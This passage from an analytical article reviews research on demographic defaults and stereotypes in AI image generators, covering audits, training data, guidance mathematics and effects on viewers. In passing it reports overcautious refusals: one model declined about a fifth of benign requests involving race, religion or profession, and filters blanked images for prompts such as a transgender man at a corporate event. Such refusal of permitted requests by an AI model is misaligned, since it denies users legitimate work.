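| "a human being" | Google | 13.5% | 24.1 | 4.16 | 30.6% |
| "a person" | OpenAI | 63.7% | 31.2 | 3.52 | 5.7% |
| "a person" | Google | 1.0% | 28.1 | 5.14 | 71.4% |
| "an individual" | OpenAI | 92.0% | 32.9 | 3.85 | 10.0% |
| "an individual" | Google | 10.2% | 25.3 | 4.46 | 48.7% |
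| "someone" | OpenAI | 27.5% | 29.0 | 3.42 | 7.0% |
| "someone" | Google | 0.5% | 28.5 | 4.49 | 30.8% |

About half of the world's people are women, but no row comes within 13 points of an even split. The OpenAI model's overall figure of 70.6% men averages four very different results, so other wordings could easily have changed it. The Google model's figure of 93.7% women depends less on wording, since every wording produced at least 86.5% women.

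The models' pictures don't match the world's range of ages. Roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15, but neither model drew many children or old people. The average age in the OpenAI model's pictures was 31.7 years, close to the world's median of about 31.

The default matches the world least well on race. Of the 3,200 people, the software classed 3,085 as white, 48 as Latino, 38 as Black, 23 as Middle Eastern and six as Asian. All the faces classed as Black or Asian came from the OpenAI model. About six in ten people live in Asia, so this default is far from typical of the world's population.

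### How white the Google default is

The race and skin-tone results agree well for the OpenAI model. The software classed 96.9% of the people in that model's pictures as white, and about nine in ten had skin of the two palest Fitzpatrick types. The results agree less well for the Google model. The software classed 95.9% of the people in its pictures as white, but 71.4% of its pictures of "a person" showed skin of type III or darker.

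This isn't a strict contradiction, because type III is roughly light olive and many people who count as white have skin that color. Only 0.4% of those pictures showed type V or VI skin. But Balestri's conclusion that the generated people cluster in the lightest categories fits the OpenAI model much better than Google's results for "a person".

The blush that Balestri noticed on women's cheeks probably isn't the main reason the two models differ in skin tone. If it were, the OpenAI model's pictures should get darker as they show more women, but its pictures of "someone", 72.5% of them women, averaged 3.42 on the Monk scale, and its pictures of "a human being", nearly all men, averaged 3.50. The Google model drew at least 99% women for both "a person" and "someone", but the averages for those two prompts differ by 0.65 points. Something else must be involved, unless the model applies much more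 make-up for one wording than for the other.

The race labels are also least reliable for the distinction that matters most here, between white, Latino and Middle Eastern people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled perceived race in 648 pictures. Their kappa score for agreement was 0.654, and they often disagreed about these three groups. Another viewer might therefore label some of the Google model's "white" women differently. The near-absence of dark-skinned people doesn't depend on that distinction, because the colour measurements show it too.

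### Women by default, men when competent

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) preregistered the prediction that image generators would depict mostly men. They asked three systems for a "color portrait photograph of a person", then for a "warm person" and a "competent person". Each model's figures below come from 64 images per prompt, made in two batches in March and April 2025.

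| Share of women | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% |

The prediction failed for "person". Two of the models drew mostly women, and DALL-E 3 was close to even, which makes it the only model in either audit whose default could match the world's mix of men and women. (With 64 images, the margin of error is about 12 points.)

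Adding "warm" changed little, while adding "competent" made the odds of a man nine times as high. This is the comparison that Bayes' rule suggested for judges, with "a person" as the baseline. Seven in eight of the people Stable Diffusion XL depicted by default were women, but when "competent" was added, all 64 were men. An auditor who tested only "person" would have missed this change and concluded that the model favours women.

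The claim that "person" means "man" clearly doesn't hold for image generators in general, given these results, and Ghosh and Caliskan's evidence for it was thin even for Stable Diffusion 2.1. They attributed the male default to English speakers' long use of "man" for everybody. That explanation predicts a male default in any model trained on English captions, so it can't by itself account for a model that draws women in 99% of its pictures of "a person".

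The markedness argument has a similar problem. In social markedness, the group that goes unnamed has higher standing, so a default of young women doesn't fit. Someone who calls the default a stereotype could reasonably reply that any narrow default misrepresents humanity, whichever group it shows, but they would be giving up the explanation based on social power, at least for gender. For race, the argument still fits the images the models produce.

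### What happens when the person is doing something

A male default is easier to find once the prompt adds a scene. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models, including versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts that didn't specify gender but included an activity, a place, an object or an occupation. Each model made 200 images per prompt. After removing images with no identifiable person and those that mixed men and women, they had almost 2.3 million left.

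Women made up about 88% of the people in images generated from prompts about looking after babies, and 3% for prompts about mowing. Prompts about most occupations, and about places such as car parks and baseball fields, produced mostly men. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that men are the general default and that women outnumber them only in stereotypically feminine scenes.

However, the size of this default depends on the list of scenes. The occupations came from a complete list of American jobs, which includes a lot of construction and machine work. Prompts of the form "a person and a pillow" were the closest to a bare "a person", and their results formed a rough bell curve that peaked at 40% women, a modest lead for men. The models seem to have a mild male default together with strong associations between genders and particular scenes.

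The researchers also replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague", and found no significant shift toward either gender. The OpenAI model's reversal between "a human being" and "someone" may be specific to that model. Small differences between such words may also matter only when the prompt contains nothing else.

Audits of newer models also focus mostly on jobs. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) covers GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. When prompted for a group, GPT Image 2 showed no significant skew toward men. Imagen 4 still drew more men, but the skew was much smaller than in its pictures of one person. Both models usually gave the groups a range of skin tones. In a single picture of a team, a model can vary the people in relation to one another, as it can in a set of pictures planned together. OpenAI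 has released Images 2.6, so these results may not describe what its users see now.

### Cars for nobody in particular

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, looked for a default person in pictures without people. They had five models draw eight kinds of object, such as cars, laptops and sofas, first with no owner in mind and then "for women", "for elderly", "for Black people" and so on. GPT-4o recorded features such as colour and body type. For each group *g*, the researchers measured how far the mix of features moved from the mix in the plain pictures:

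shift(*g*) = average over features of JS(plain pictures, pictures for *g*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For example, it is 0 when two sets of pictures have the same mix of colours and 1 when they have no colours in common.

Averaged over the five models, the shift was smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234). It was largest for elderly people (0.302), women (0.295) and Latinx people (0.291). Choi and colleagues infer that middle-aged and white people are implicitly over-represented in the models' defaults.

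Some individual models depart from the average pattern. For Qwen-Image, a Chinese model, the plain objects were slightly closer to those for Asian people (0.233) than to those for white people (0.239). For Flux 2 Pro, they were closer to those for women than to those for men. Each set contained only 20 pictures, and about a quarter of the shifts were not significant at the 1% level. The reported correlation across models and objects averages only 0.37, although Choi and colleagues call the pattern "remarkably robust".

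A plain toaster has no race, so it can't over-represent anyone the way a face can. A small shift may only mean that the words "for white people" give a model little information about how a toaster should look, while the model associates "for women" with pink. That would still be an asymmetry in which groups are treated as needing a special design, but it is closer to markedness than to under-representation.

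### Who appears in the training pictures

OpenAI and Google don't disclose all the pictures their models learned from, so researchers study LAION, a family of public datasets that pair images from the web with their captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of the largest. Girrbach and colleagues studied another, LAION-400M, and recovered about 376 million of its 400 million pairs. They used software to draw a box around every person, then trained classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of the roughly 200 million people whose boxes were large enough.

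Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. The rest were unclear or contained people of both genders. White people were the largest labelled group, at about 28% of all boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes.

To compare these figures with a default, we have to leave out the unclear cases. Without them, men are about 55% of the people with a gender label, and white people are more than 56% of those with a race label.

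| | Men | White |
|---|---|---|
| World population | about half | a minority |
| LAION-400M, labelled people | about 55% | more than 56% |
| OpenAI model, four neutral prompts | 70.6% | 96.9% |
| Google model, four neutral prompts | 6.3% | 95.9% |

If the companies' training pictures resemble LAION, the defaults match neither the world nor the data. White people are much more common in the data than in the world, and much more common still in the defaults. The data contain slightly more men than women, while the OpenAI model shows a larger share of men than the data and the other model shows a smaller one. Balestri suggests that the OpenAI model's male skew may follow uncurated internet pictures more closely, but a dataset with 55% men doesn't explain why 99.2% of the people that model depicts are men.

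The data predict a good deal about which words produce men and which produce women. Girrbach's team took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and compared the share of women in LAION-400M images whose captions contain each word with the share in images Stable Diffusion drew for it. A linear fit explained 64% of the variation for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

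The fit means that words that occur with more women in the data tend to produce more women in the output, but not that the model reproduces the data's proportions. A straight line would also fit perfectly if the model turned every 60% majority into 70% and every 70% majority into 90%. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't white.

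### Captions that name the exception

Part of the gap between the data and the default comes from comparing the wrong captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They made 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, their measure is:

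amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

A positive number means the model's images are further from an even split than its training data. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, which are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But many training captions include a gender, as in "female engineer", and the prompt doesn't. In the training images whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated images. The researchers then repeated the comparison for all the occupations, making the captions more and more like the prompts. These are the results for version 1.4.

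| What the researchers compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Generated images with all training images whose captions name the job | 12.57 |
| The same, without captions that mention gender | 8.66 |
| The same as the first row, but with captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Images generated from the captions themselves with the original images | 0.68 |
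| The same, without captions that mention gender | 2.05 |

Mismatched captions therefore account for about two-thirds of the apparent amplification when the prompts stay short. The fall to 0.68 is less impressive than it looks, because a prompt like "female mechanic" specifies the gender and the model only has to follow it. The last row avoids this problem and still shows an 84% drop.

The captions also provide evidence that people mention gender when it is the exception, which the markedness argument had only assumed. They mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Across the 62 jobs, the more women there were in the pictures, the less often captions pointed out that someone was a woman. Who counts as the exception therefore depends on the job, which fits defaults that vary by job better than a single default of "man" everywhere.

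Copying its captions faithfully does not make the model faultless, because users write short prompts and so get the 10% rather than the 25%. "Matching the training data" can mean matching all the pictures of engineers or only those with captions like the user's prompt, and Stable Diffusion comes much closer to matching the second group.

Even with both restrictions, the wording of the prompt mattered. The average gap was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of…" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of…". "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. The word "portrait" in Weinmann and colleagues' prompts may have affected their results too.

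*Fair Diffusion* (2023), an earlier comparison, found that Stable Diffusion did not consistently amplify the gender bias in LAION-5B. The model's bias was stronger than the dataset's for firefighters, about equal for coaches and weaker for designers.

### How guidance enlarges an association

Classifier-free guidance can push a default further from the data even if the network has learned the data perfectly. During training, developers blank out some of the captions, so the network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation it computes two directions, *u*(*x*, *t*, *y*) with the prompt *y* and *u*(*x*, *t*) without it. The program then combines them:

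guided direction = (1 − *w*) · *u*(*x*, *t*) + *w* · *u*(*x*, *t*, *y*)

The number *w* is the guidance strength. At *w* = 1, the program follows the direction with the prompt. At higher values it overshoots, moving further from what the network would have drawn without a prompt. Older versions of Stable Diffusion commonly use *w* = 7.5.

In an idealised version of the method, the images would follow a distribution proportional to:

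*p*(*x*)^(1 − *w*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)^*w*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image without a prompt. Suppose that the prompt "a person" changes how often men and women appear but nothing else about how they look. The odds of a man under guidance are then:

guided odds = odds with prompt × (odds with prompt / odds without prompt)^(*w* − 1)

A model that has learned to draw 60% men for "a person" has odds of 1.5 men to each woman. If men and women are equally common among the people it draws without a prompt, guidance at *w* = 7.5 raises the odds to 1.5 × 1.5^6.5, or about 21 to 1, which is 95% men. If men are also 60% of the people it draws without a prompt, the ratio in brackets is 1, and guidance leaves the share of men at 60%.

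| Men without a prompt | Men learned for "a person" | Men after guidance, *w* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 55% | 60% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 8% |

In the last row, men are the majority both with and without the prompt, yet the guided pictures show almost only women, because the prompt makes men slightly less likely. Guidance magnifies whatever the prompt changes, so it doesn't always favour the majority. The ratio in brackets is the same one used earlier to distinguish a stereotype about judges from a general default.

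Guidance may help explain why job titles give more extreme results than "a person and a pillow" does. A job title shifts the gender balance a lot and a pillow shifts it less, so guidance would have a larger shift to magnify with the job title.

Guidance and caption habits, both ordinary mechanisms, could together turn a balanced dataset into an almost entirely white default. In the earlier invented training set, which was half white, caption habits alone produced a default that was 69% white. With guidance at 7.5, the idealised formula raises that to 99.8%. These percentages are made up, so they show only that such an effect is possible.

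Real samplers only approximate the formula because they combine the two directions separately at each noise level, which generally doesn't produce the distribution above. The network's estimates also contain errors, and a prompt always changes more than one thing about a picture. OpenAI has described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, so this account may not apply to its models in the same way. The practical test is to count the people in images generated with different values of *w* and everything else fixed.

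Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, experimented with samplers, the procedures that turn a trained network's predictions into an image. They used Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately biased sets of digits and faces. Changing the sampler's settings could raise or lower bias without any change to the trained model. A default therefore depends on both the model and its settings, so two services that run the same model could have different defaults.

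The network's design may also matter. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) attributes the amplification of bias to network depth. Girrbach and colleagues found that the larger of the five models they tested were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

### Changes after training and before drawing

None of this explains why Google's model draws women and OpenAI's draws men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, and Weinmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the many women in their results. But a company trying to increase diversity would probably also have varied race, as Google did in 2024. Almost all the people in the new model's pictures were classed as white.

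Another possibility is that developers tune models toward pictures that users like. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, expected such tuning to make generated faces unusually attractive, and their raters did find them so. The tuning might also favour young women, but this is a guess, and it would not explain the men in the OpenAI model's pictures.

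A commercial system may also change the prompt before the image model receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* reports a test of this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English with no country named. They then added a place and translated the prompt into a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of place and language. Their score compares the rewritten versions, using lists of numbers *e* that represent the meaning of each text:

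markedness = 1 − cos(*e*(no place), *e*(named place))

The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, so the rewritten text for "a living room" was closest to that for an American living room. The United Kingdom had the next lowest scores, and Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47. The ranking may partly reflect language, because the prompts for the United States and the United Kingdom were in English, like the baseline.

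A second experiment isolated the effect of the rewriting. The researchers gave original and rewritten versions of English prompts, which named one of four countries or no country, to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only in the pictures from rewritten prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, since the image models added bindis and curry even when given the original prompts. For the United States, culturally distinctive items appeared only with rewritten prompts.

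This is good evidence that a rewriter can introduce stereotypes that the image model would not have added, though it concerns culture rather than gender or race. A rewriter that turned "a person" into "a young woman in soft window light" would set the person's gender before the image model ran. Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so we can't tell from the audit whether the image model or an earlier step determined the gender of the people in the images.

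## How models draw a named group, and requests that contradict the default

When a prompt names a group, even a narrow definition of "stereotype" can apply, because auditors can check whether the model shows that group with an attribute more often than it shows other groups with it.

### What a nationality adds to a picture

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) studied an early model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers started from SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities, such as that Mexicans wear sombreros and that Germans are practical. Some attributes, like being practical, are hard to show in a picture, so the researchers kept only the 385 of 1,994 that three annotators all thought an image could show.

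The model drew 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities, using prompts that gave only the nationality. Annotators then marked what they could see in each picture, choosing from that group's stereotypical attributes and an equal number of random ones. This produced 40,057 annotated pairs of an image and an attribute. For each group, the researchers computed:

stereotypical tendency = how often annotators saw the stereotypical attributes / how often they saw the random ones

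On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear. For example, annotators marked "poor" as present in about half of the pictures of Bangladeshis.

The scores for single countries are much less reliable than the average. Nigerians scored 27, but annotators saw the stereotypical attributes only 8% of the time. The ratio is large because they almost never saw the random ones. For Spanish, Chilean and French people, the random attributes were more common than the stereotypical ones. The results also list "Nepali" at 5.94 and "Nepal" at 0.62, so a small change in the label can reverse the finding.

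Some of the attributes are also questionable as stereotypes. The list for Sudanese people includes "dark" as well as "thin", "skinny" and "underweight". Showing Sudanese people with dark skin is hardly a distortion, but a model that makes them look underfed is harder to defend. Jha and colleagues accept that not every such attribute is undesirable, and they leave developers to judge which ones are.

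They also combined their results with SeeGULL's ratings of how offensive each stereotype is. By this measure, pictures of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia were more offensive than others, while pictures of Australians, Swedes, Danes and Norwegians were among the least offensive.

### Stereotypical pull

Jha and colleagues also measured what they call stereotypical pull, which is how much closer a group's default image lies to stereotypical images of the group than to non-stereotypical ones. They had the model draw "a Bangladeshi person", for example, then Bangladeshis with a stereotypical attribute such as "poor", then Bangladeshis with a non-stereotypical attribute such as "rich". If *S* is the average CLIP similarity between two sets of pictures, then:

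pull = *S*(default, stereotypical) − *S*(default, non-stereotypical)

The pull was positive for 121 of the 135 groups. These are some of the results:

| Group | Default and stereotypical | Default and non-stereotypical | Pull | Stereotypical and non-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudanese | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.02 | 0.961 |
| Ethiopian | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.01 | 0.945 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.03 | 0.910 |
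| Swiss | 0.883 | 0.834 | 0.05 | 0.827 |
| Australian | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.04 | 0.793 |
| Canadian | 0.944 | 0.813 | 0.13 | 0.836 |
| Swedish | 0.843 | 0.859 | −0.02 | 0.760 |

By this formula, the Canadian pull is about seven times the South Sudanese one, although according to the paper's abstract the pull is "even more prominent" for groups from the Global South. The figures in the last column, however, are higher for the Global South. Pictures of a rich and a poor Bangladeshi looked much alike, while those of a rich and a poor Swiss person were easy to tell apart.

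That may be a worse fault than a large pull. When the added word barely changes the picture, the stereotypical and non-stereotypical versions are nearly the same, so the default can't be much closer to one than to the other, and the pull is small. A Canadian who dislikes the default can at least get a different picture by describing one.

Part of the regional difference may come from CLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan found that it gives lower similarity scores to two photographs of white people than to two photographs of people from any other group. Jha and colleagues expected their findings to hold for other models but tested only one.

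### One look per country

Ghosh and Caliskan found a similar lack of variety in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared the pictures from each prompt with one another and reported how much the similarity scores varied. The variance was between 0.10 and 0.12 for people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Canada. For people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, it was below 0.01. (Variance is an imperfect measure here, since pictures that all differed to the same degree would also score low.)

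Pictures of people from the United States and Australia, the countries that "a person" most resembled, were varied, while those for Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, which it resembled least, had little variety. Ghosh and Caliskan attribute this difference to how well the training data cover each group. If they are right, a shortage of training data on a group could cause both kinds of default. A model trained on few pictures of Ethiopians would rarely draw one for "a person", and would draw them in only a few ways when asked.

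Captions could also link the two defaults. People tend to mention a nationality when it matters to the picture, so "an Ethiopian woman" is more likely to describe a photograph from a travel magazine than one from a staff directory. Ordinary photographs of Ethiopians would then have captions like "a woman" or "an accountant", or be missing from the data. A model trained on such captions would learn the word "Ethiopian" mostly from unusual pictures. This is a guess for nationality, but Seshadri and colleagues found the same captioning habit for gender.

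Classifier-free guidance could then exaggerate whatever the captions contain. The idealised formula for guidance can be rewritten as:

*p*(*x* | *y*) · [*p*(*x* | *y*) / *p*(*x*)]^(*w* − 1)

This formula has the same form as Bordalo and colleagues' formula for human stereotypes. The ratio in brackets corresponds to representativeness and *w* − 1 to the exponent θ, but the ratio here compares the group with pictures in general rather than with other groups.

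Suppose 10% of pictures captioned "a Mexican person" include a sombrero, compared with 1% of pictures in general. Under the formula, a guidance strength of 2 raises the share to 55%, and a strength of 7.5 raises it to nearly 100%. The example is invented, but it shows how a model that had learned accurate proportions could, in principle, still produce stereotypes in the economists' sense.

### Identities that need a visible sign

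Many disabilities are invisible, and so is being transgender. When a prompt describes a person in either way, the model can draw someone who looks like anyone else, or it can add a visual cue to identify them, and the most recognisable cues are often stereotypes.

In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people found that image generators repeatedly reduced each disability to an archetype. A follow-up study, *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), describes the patterns as unhappy-looking people in wheelchairs, badly drawn assistive devices, and figures that seem to come from superhero or horror films.

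The follow-up also shows that some users want these signs. In it, 103 people rated how likely they would be to use particular DALL-E 3 images in a presentation about people with disabilities. Many wanted the person to "look disabled", and one wrote that the wheelchair was all they needed to see. Among the images that the researchers considered free of stereotypes, the lowest-rated showed a person with bipolar disorder in a grocery store. It scored low mainly because the person didn't look disabled enough. In separate interviews, a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful-looking figure because it didn't show the anger and stress she knew from experience.

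People who read a one-page explanation of disability stereotypes became less willing to use the stereotyped images. Among those who received only that page, the average rating fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) studied how DALL-E 2, DALL-E mini and Stable Diffusion 1.5 depict people whose gender differs from the one recorded at birth. Six annotators described 984 of the images. Nudity appeared in 12% of the images for transgender terms and 14% for "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for plain words such as "woman". The models often drew flags for "queer" (18%), and symbols or text for non-binary terms (28%). For "two-spirit", they often drew two people, usually in an approximation of traditional dress.

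Even the word "cisgender" led to nudity in 8% of images, although it describes most of the people a model draws for "a woman". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the letters "gender" in the word are the cause. Naming the majority group can therefore change how a model depicts it, as one would expect if the word is rare in ordinary captions.

Stable Diffusion's safety filters replaced some images with black squares, most often when the prompt included the word "transgender". One of these prompts was for a transgender man at a corporate event. The filters still let some pornographic images through.

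Ungless and colleagues surveyed 35 non-cisgender people about several simple fixes. Respondents strongly disliked the idea of ignoring identity terms in prompts or adding a warning that the image might be offensive. They preferred better training data, although some worried about the safety of collecting labelled pictures of a vulnerable group. Most respondents were white, and nearly all lived in North America, Europe or Australia.

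### Three versions of the same scene

These studies don't show what happens when a user explicitly asks for something other than the default. *IMPLICIT-Bench*, published in September 2026, tests this with its sets of three prompts. In each set, the first prompt shows the model's default, the second agrees with a stereotype, and the third contradicts it. One set asks for "a person sprinting on a track field", then for the same scene with "a Black person", and then with "a White person".

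The stereotypes come from two collections that people wrote to test language models. A language model turned them into 4,705 candidate triplets, and Qwen-Image drew three pictures for every prompt. Two other models then scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how stereotypical it was. If *n*, *s* and *a* are the scores for the neutral, stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pictures, the lean is:

lean = |*n* − *a*| − |*n* − *s*|

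A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotypical one. The researchers kept the 1,831 triplets that received a positive average lean from at least one of the two judges.

On those triplets, 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. The researchers selected the triplets for having a stereotyped default, so the 52% is not a general rate. When they generated new pictures for 300 of the triplets they had kept and 300 they had rejected, 61% of the kept triplets leaned toward the stereotype again, compared with 9% of the rejected ones. The defaults are therefore mostly real, but they don't occur in every scene.

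Many of the "neutral" prompts also contain cues. Another language model checked 300 candidate triplets and classified only 37% of the neutral scenes as having no cue for either side. One prompt is "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait", which suggests modest means, so a model that draws poor Eritreans in response may partly be following the prompt.

The benchmark mixes two kinds of default. The sprinting prompt leaves open which group appears, while the Eritrean prompt names the group and leaves open whether the people are rich or poor. The published results don't separate the two, so they can't show which is harder to override.

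The researchers scored the neutral pictures from four models:

| Model | Average stereotype score, 0–5 | Pictures that match the prompt | Requests that returned a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

GPT Image 2 was the best at drawing what the prompt described, but it also had the highest stereotype score, even though the researchers had chosen the triplets for Qwen-Image's defaults, which should have raised Qwen-Image's score the most. Better prompt-following evidently doesn't remove a default when the prompt doesn't specify that detail. Google's model had the lowest stereotype score, but it returned no picture for about a fifth of the requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or profession.

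### Asking for the opposite

To test explicit requests, the researchers grouped the triplets by how many of Qwen-Image's three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. A judge then recorded which attribute, if either, appeared in the pictures from the explicit prompts.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Success when the request agrees with it | Success when the request contradicts it | Stereotype drawn despite a contradicting request |
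|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| One or two | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| All three | 97% | 54% | 31% |

The gap between 97% and 54% is striking, but the 97% is weak evidence that the model follows instructions. Suppose that a model follows a request with probability *f* and otherwise draws its default, which shows the stereotype with probability *D*. Then:

success when agreeing = *f* + (1 − *f*) · *D*

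success when contradicting = *f*

If *D* is 1, requests that agree with the default always succeed, even if the model ignores every request. If *D* is 0, they succeed as often as requests that contradict the default, which is nearly the case in the first row.

The third column doesn't fall as the default gets stronger, so a strong default doesn't seem to make contradicting requests fail more often. When a request fails and there is no default, the picture usually shows neither attribute, but when the default is strong, about two-thirds of failures show the stereotype the user was trying to avoid.

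Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern more severely. Where its own default was strongest, requests that agreed with the default succeeded 96% of the time and requests that contradicted it succeeded 38% of the time. Of the pictures for contradicting requests, 48% showed the stereotype. A second judge and a new set of Qwen-Image pictures gave similar results.

Some of the failures occur because an attribute is hard to see. The judges could rarely tell sexual orientation, nationality, wealth or disability from the pictures, whichever side the prompt requested. But leaving out those four categories barely changes the success rate for requests that contradict the strongest defaults, and some failures involve attributes that are easy to see. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

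### Correcting a default without knowing what it is

The researchers also tried to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults on the neutral prompts. One method had a language model rewrite the prompt. The other, called steering, changed the list of numbers *e* that represents the prompt:

new *e* = *e* + 2 · (anti-stereotypical text − stereotypical text)

Each text in the brackets stands for its own list of numbers, so for the mover the change points from "man" toward "woman". A method can lower the stereotype score simply by drawing a different scene, so the researchers gave credit only to pictures that still matched the original prompt:

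score = 100 × average of [match × (1 − stereotype score / 5)]

Here "match" is 1 if the picture fits the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Unmodified, Qwen-Image scored 27.4.

| What the method knew about the stereotype | Best change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.8 |
| The closest entry in the collection | +2.9 |
| The closest entry, with the right one removed | −1.2 |
| The right entry | +9.5 |

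The search for the closest entry found the right one only 40% of the time. For an army commander, the relevant contrast was between intimidating and kind, but after the researchers removed that entry, the search returned one about smart and scruffy clothes. A general instruction to be less stereotypical did no better, since the rewriter turned a mover into "a professional mover" in work clothes and did not specify a gender.

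Even the gain of 9.5 points came with a drop in the share of pictures that matched the prompt, from 87.5% to 67.5%. A third judge, which had no part in building the test, also rated the pictures as less stereotypical when the methods had the right entry, but its ratings showed no significant improvement in the combined score.

### Whether users can simply ask

In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, the model drew the opposite of what the user had requested in 31% of pictures. At least in those scenes, the default does more than fill in details missing from the prompt. This weakens the defense that a user who wants someone other than the typical person can ask, because asking only helps if the model then drops the default.

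The chance of success varies by prompt, and someone who wants an image of a woman working as a mover may not get one however often they try. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user whose request agreed with a strong default would need 1.03 attempts on average, and one whose request contradicted it would need about 1.9, which would be a small burden.

The defence is stronger for newer commercial models. *IMPLICIT-Bench* tested contradicting requests only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. GPT Image 2 may well handle them better, because it followed the neutral prompts closely. The results also don't cover the simplest case, in which a user who got a man for "a person" asks for "a woman" without describing a scene.

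Users can ask only for what they know how to describe. Participants interviewed by Mack and colleagues often recognised a stereotype in a DALL-E 3 image but struggled to write a prompt that removed it. One participant had a blind client who told her about putting a finger inside a glass to feel when it was full. The participant asked for a picture of a blind woman pouring milk this way, but none of the five images showed it, even after she described the action in detail. She said "maybe it's not a thing" and began to doubt what her client had told her.

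## Whether default images change what viewers believe

A skewed default can mislead viewers or make some people feel left out, whether or not anyone calls it a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) call the first pragmatic harm, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and the second experiential harm, how bad people say the images make them feel. Researchers have tested for both, but mostly with pictures of people in particular jobs.

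### Learning who does a job

The experiment closest to testing a neutral prompt used a search engine. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the local word for "person" in 52 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Countries with more gender inequality tended to get more pictures of men. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

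The researchers then showed 130 Americans pictures in these proportions, presented as search results for four jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig-maker). For some jobs a participant saw nine men for every woman, and for others an even split. Beforehand, most participants guessed that a peruker would be a man. Afterwards, they thought a woman was more likely than a man to hold the job 31% of the time for jobs with the nine-to-one pictures and 58% of the time for jobs with the even split. The reported statistics imply that when participants had to hire either a man or a woman, they chose the woman 39% of the time for the nine-to-one jobs and 64% of the time for the others.

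This supports the view that a skewed default is a harmful bias even when no picture demeans anyone, since the proportions alone changed whom people hired. But the participants knew almost nothing about perukers, so it was sensible of them to treat the pictures as evidence. Suppose that someone's first estimate *m* of the share of men counts for as much as *k* past observations, and that they then see *n* pictures in which the share of men is *s*. A simple model of learning gives:

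new estimate = (*k* · *m* + *n* · *s*) / (*k* + *n*)

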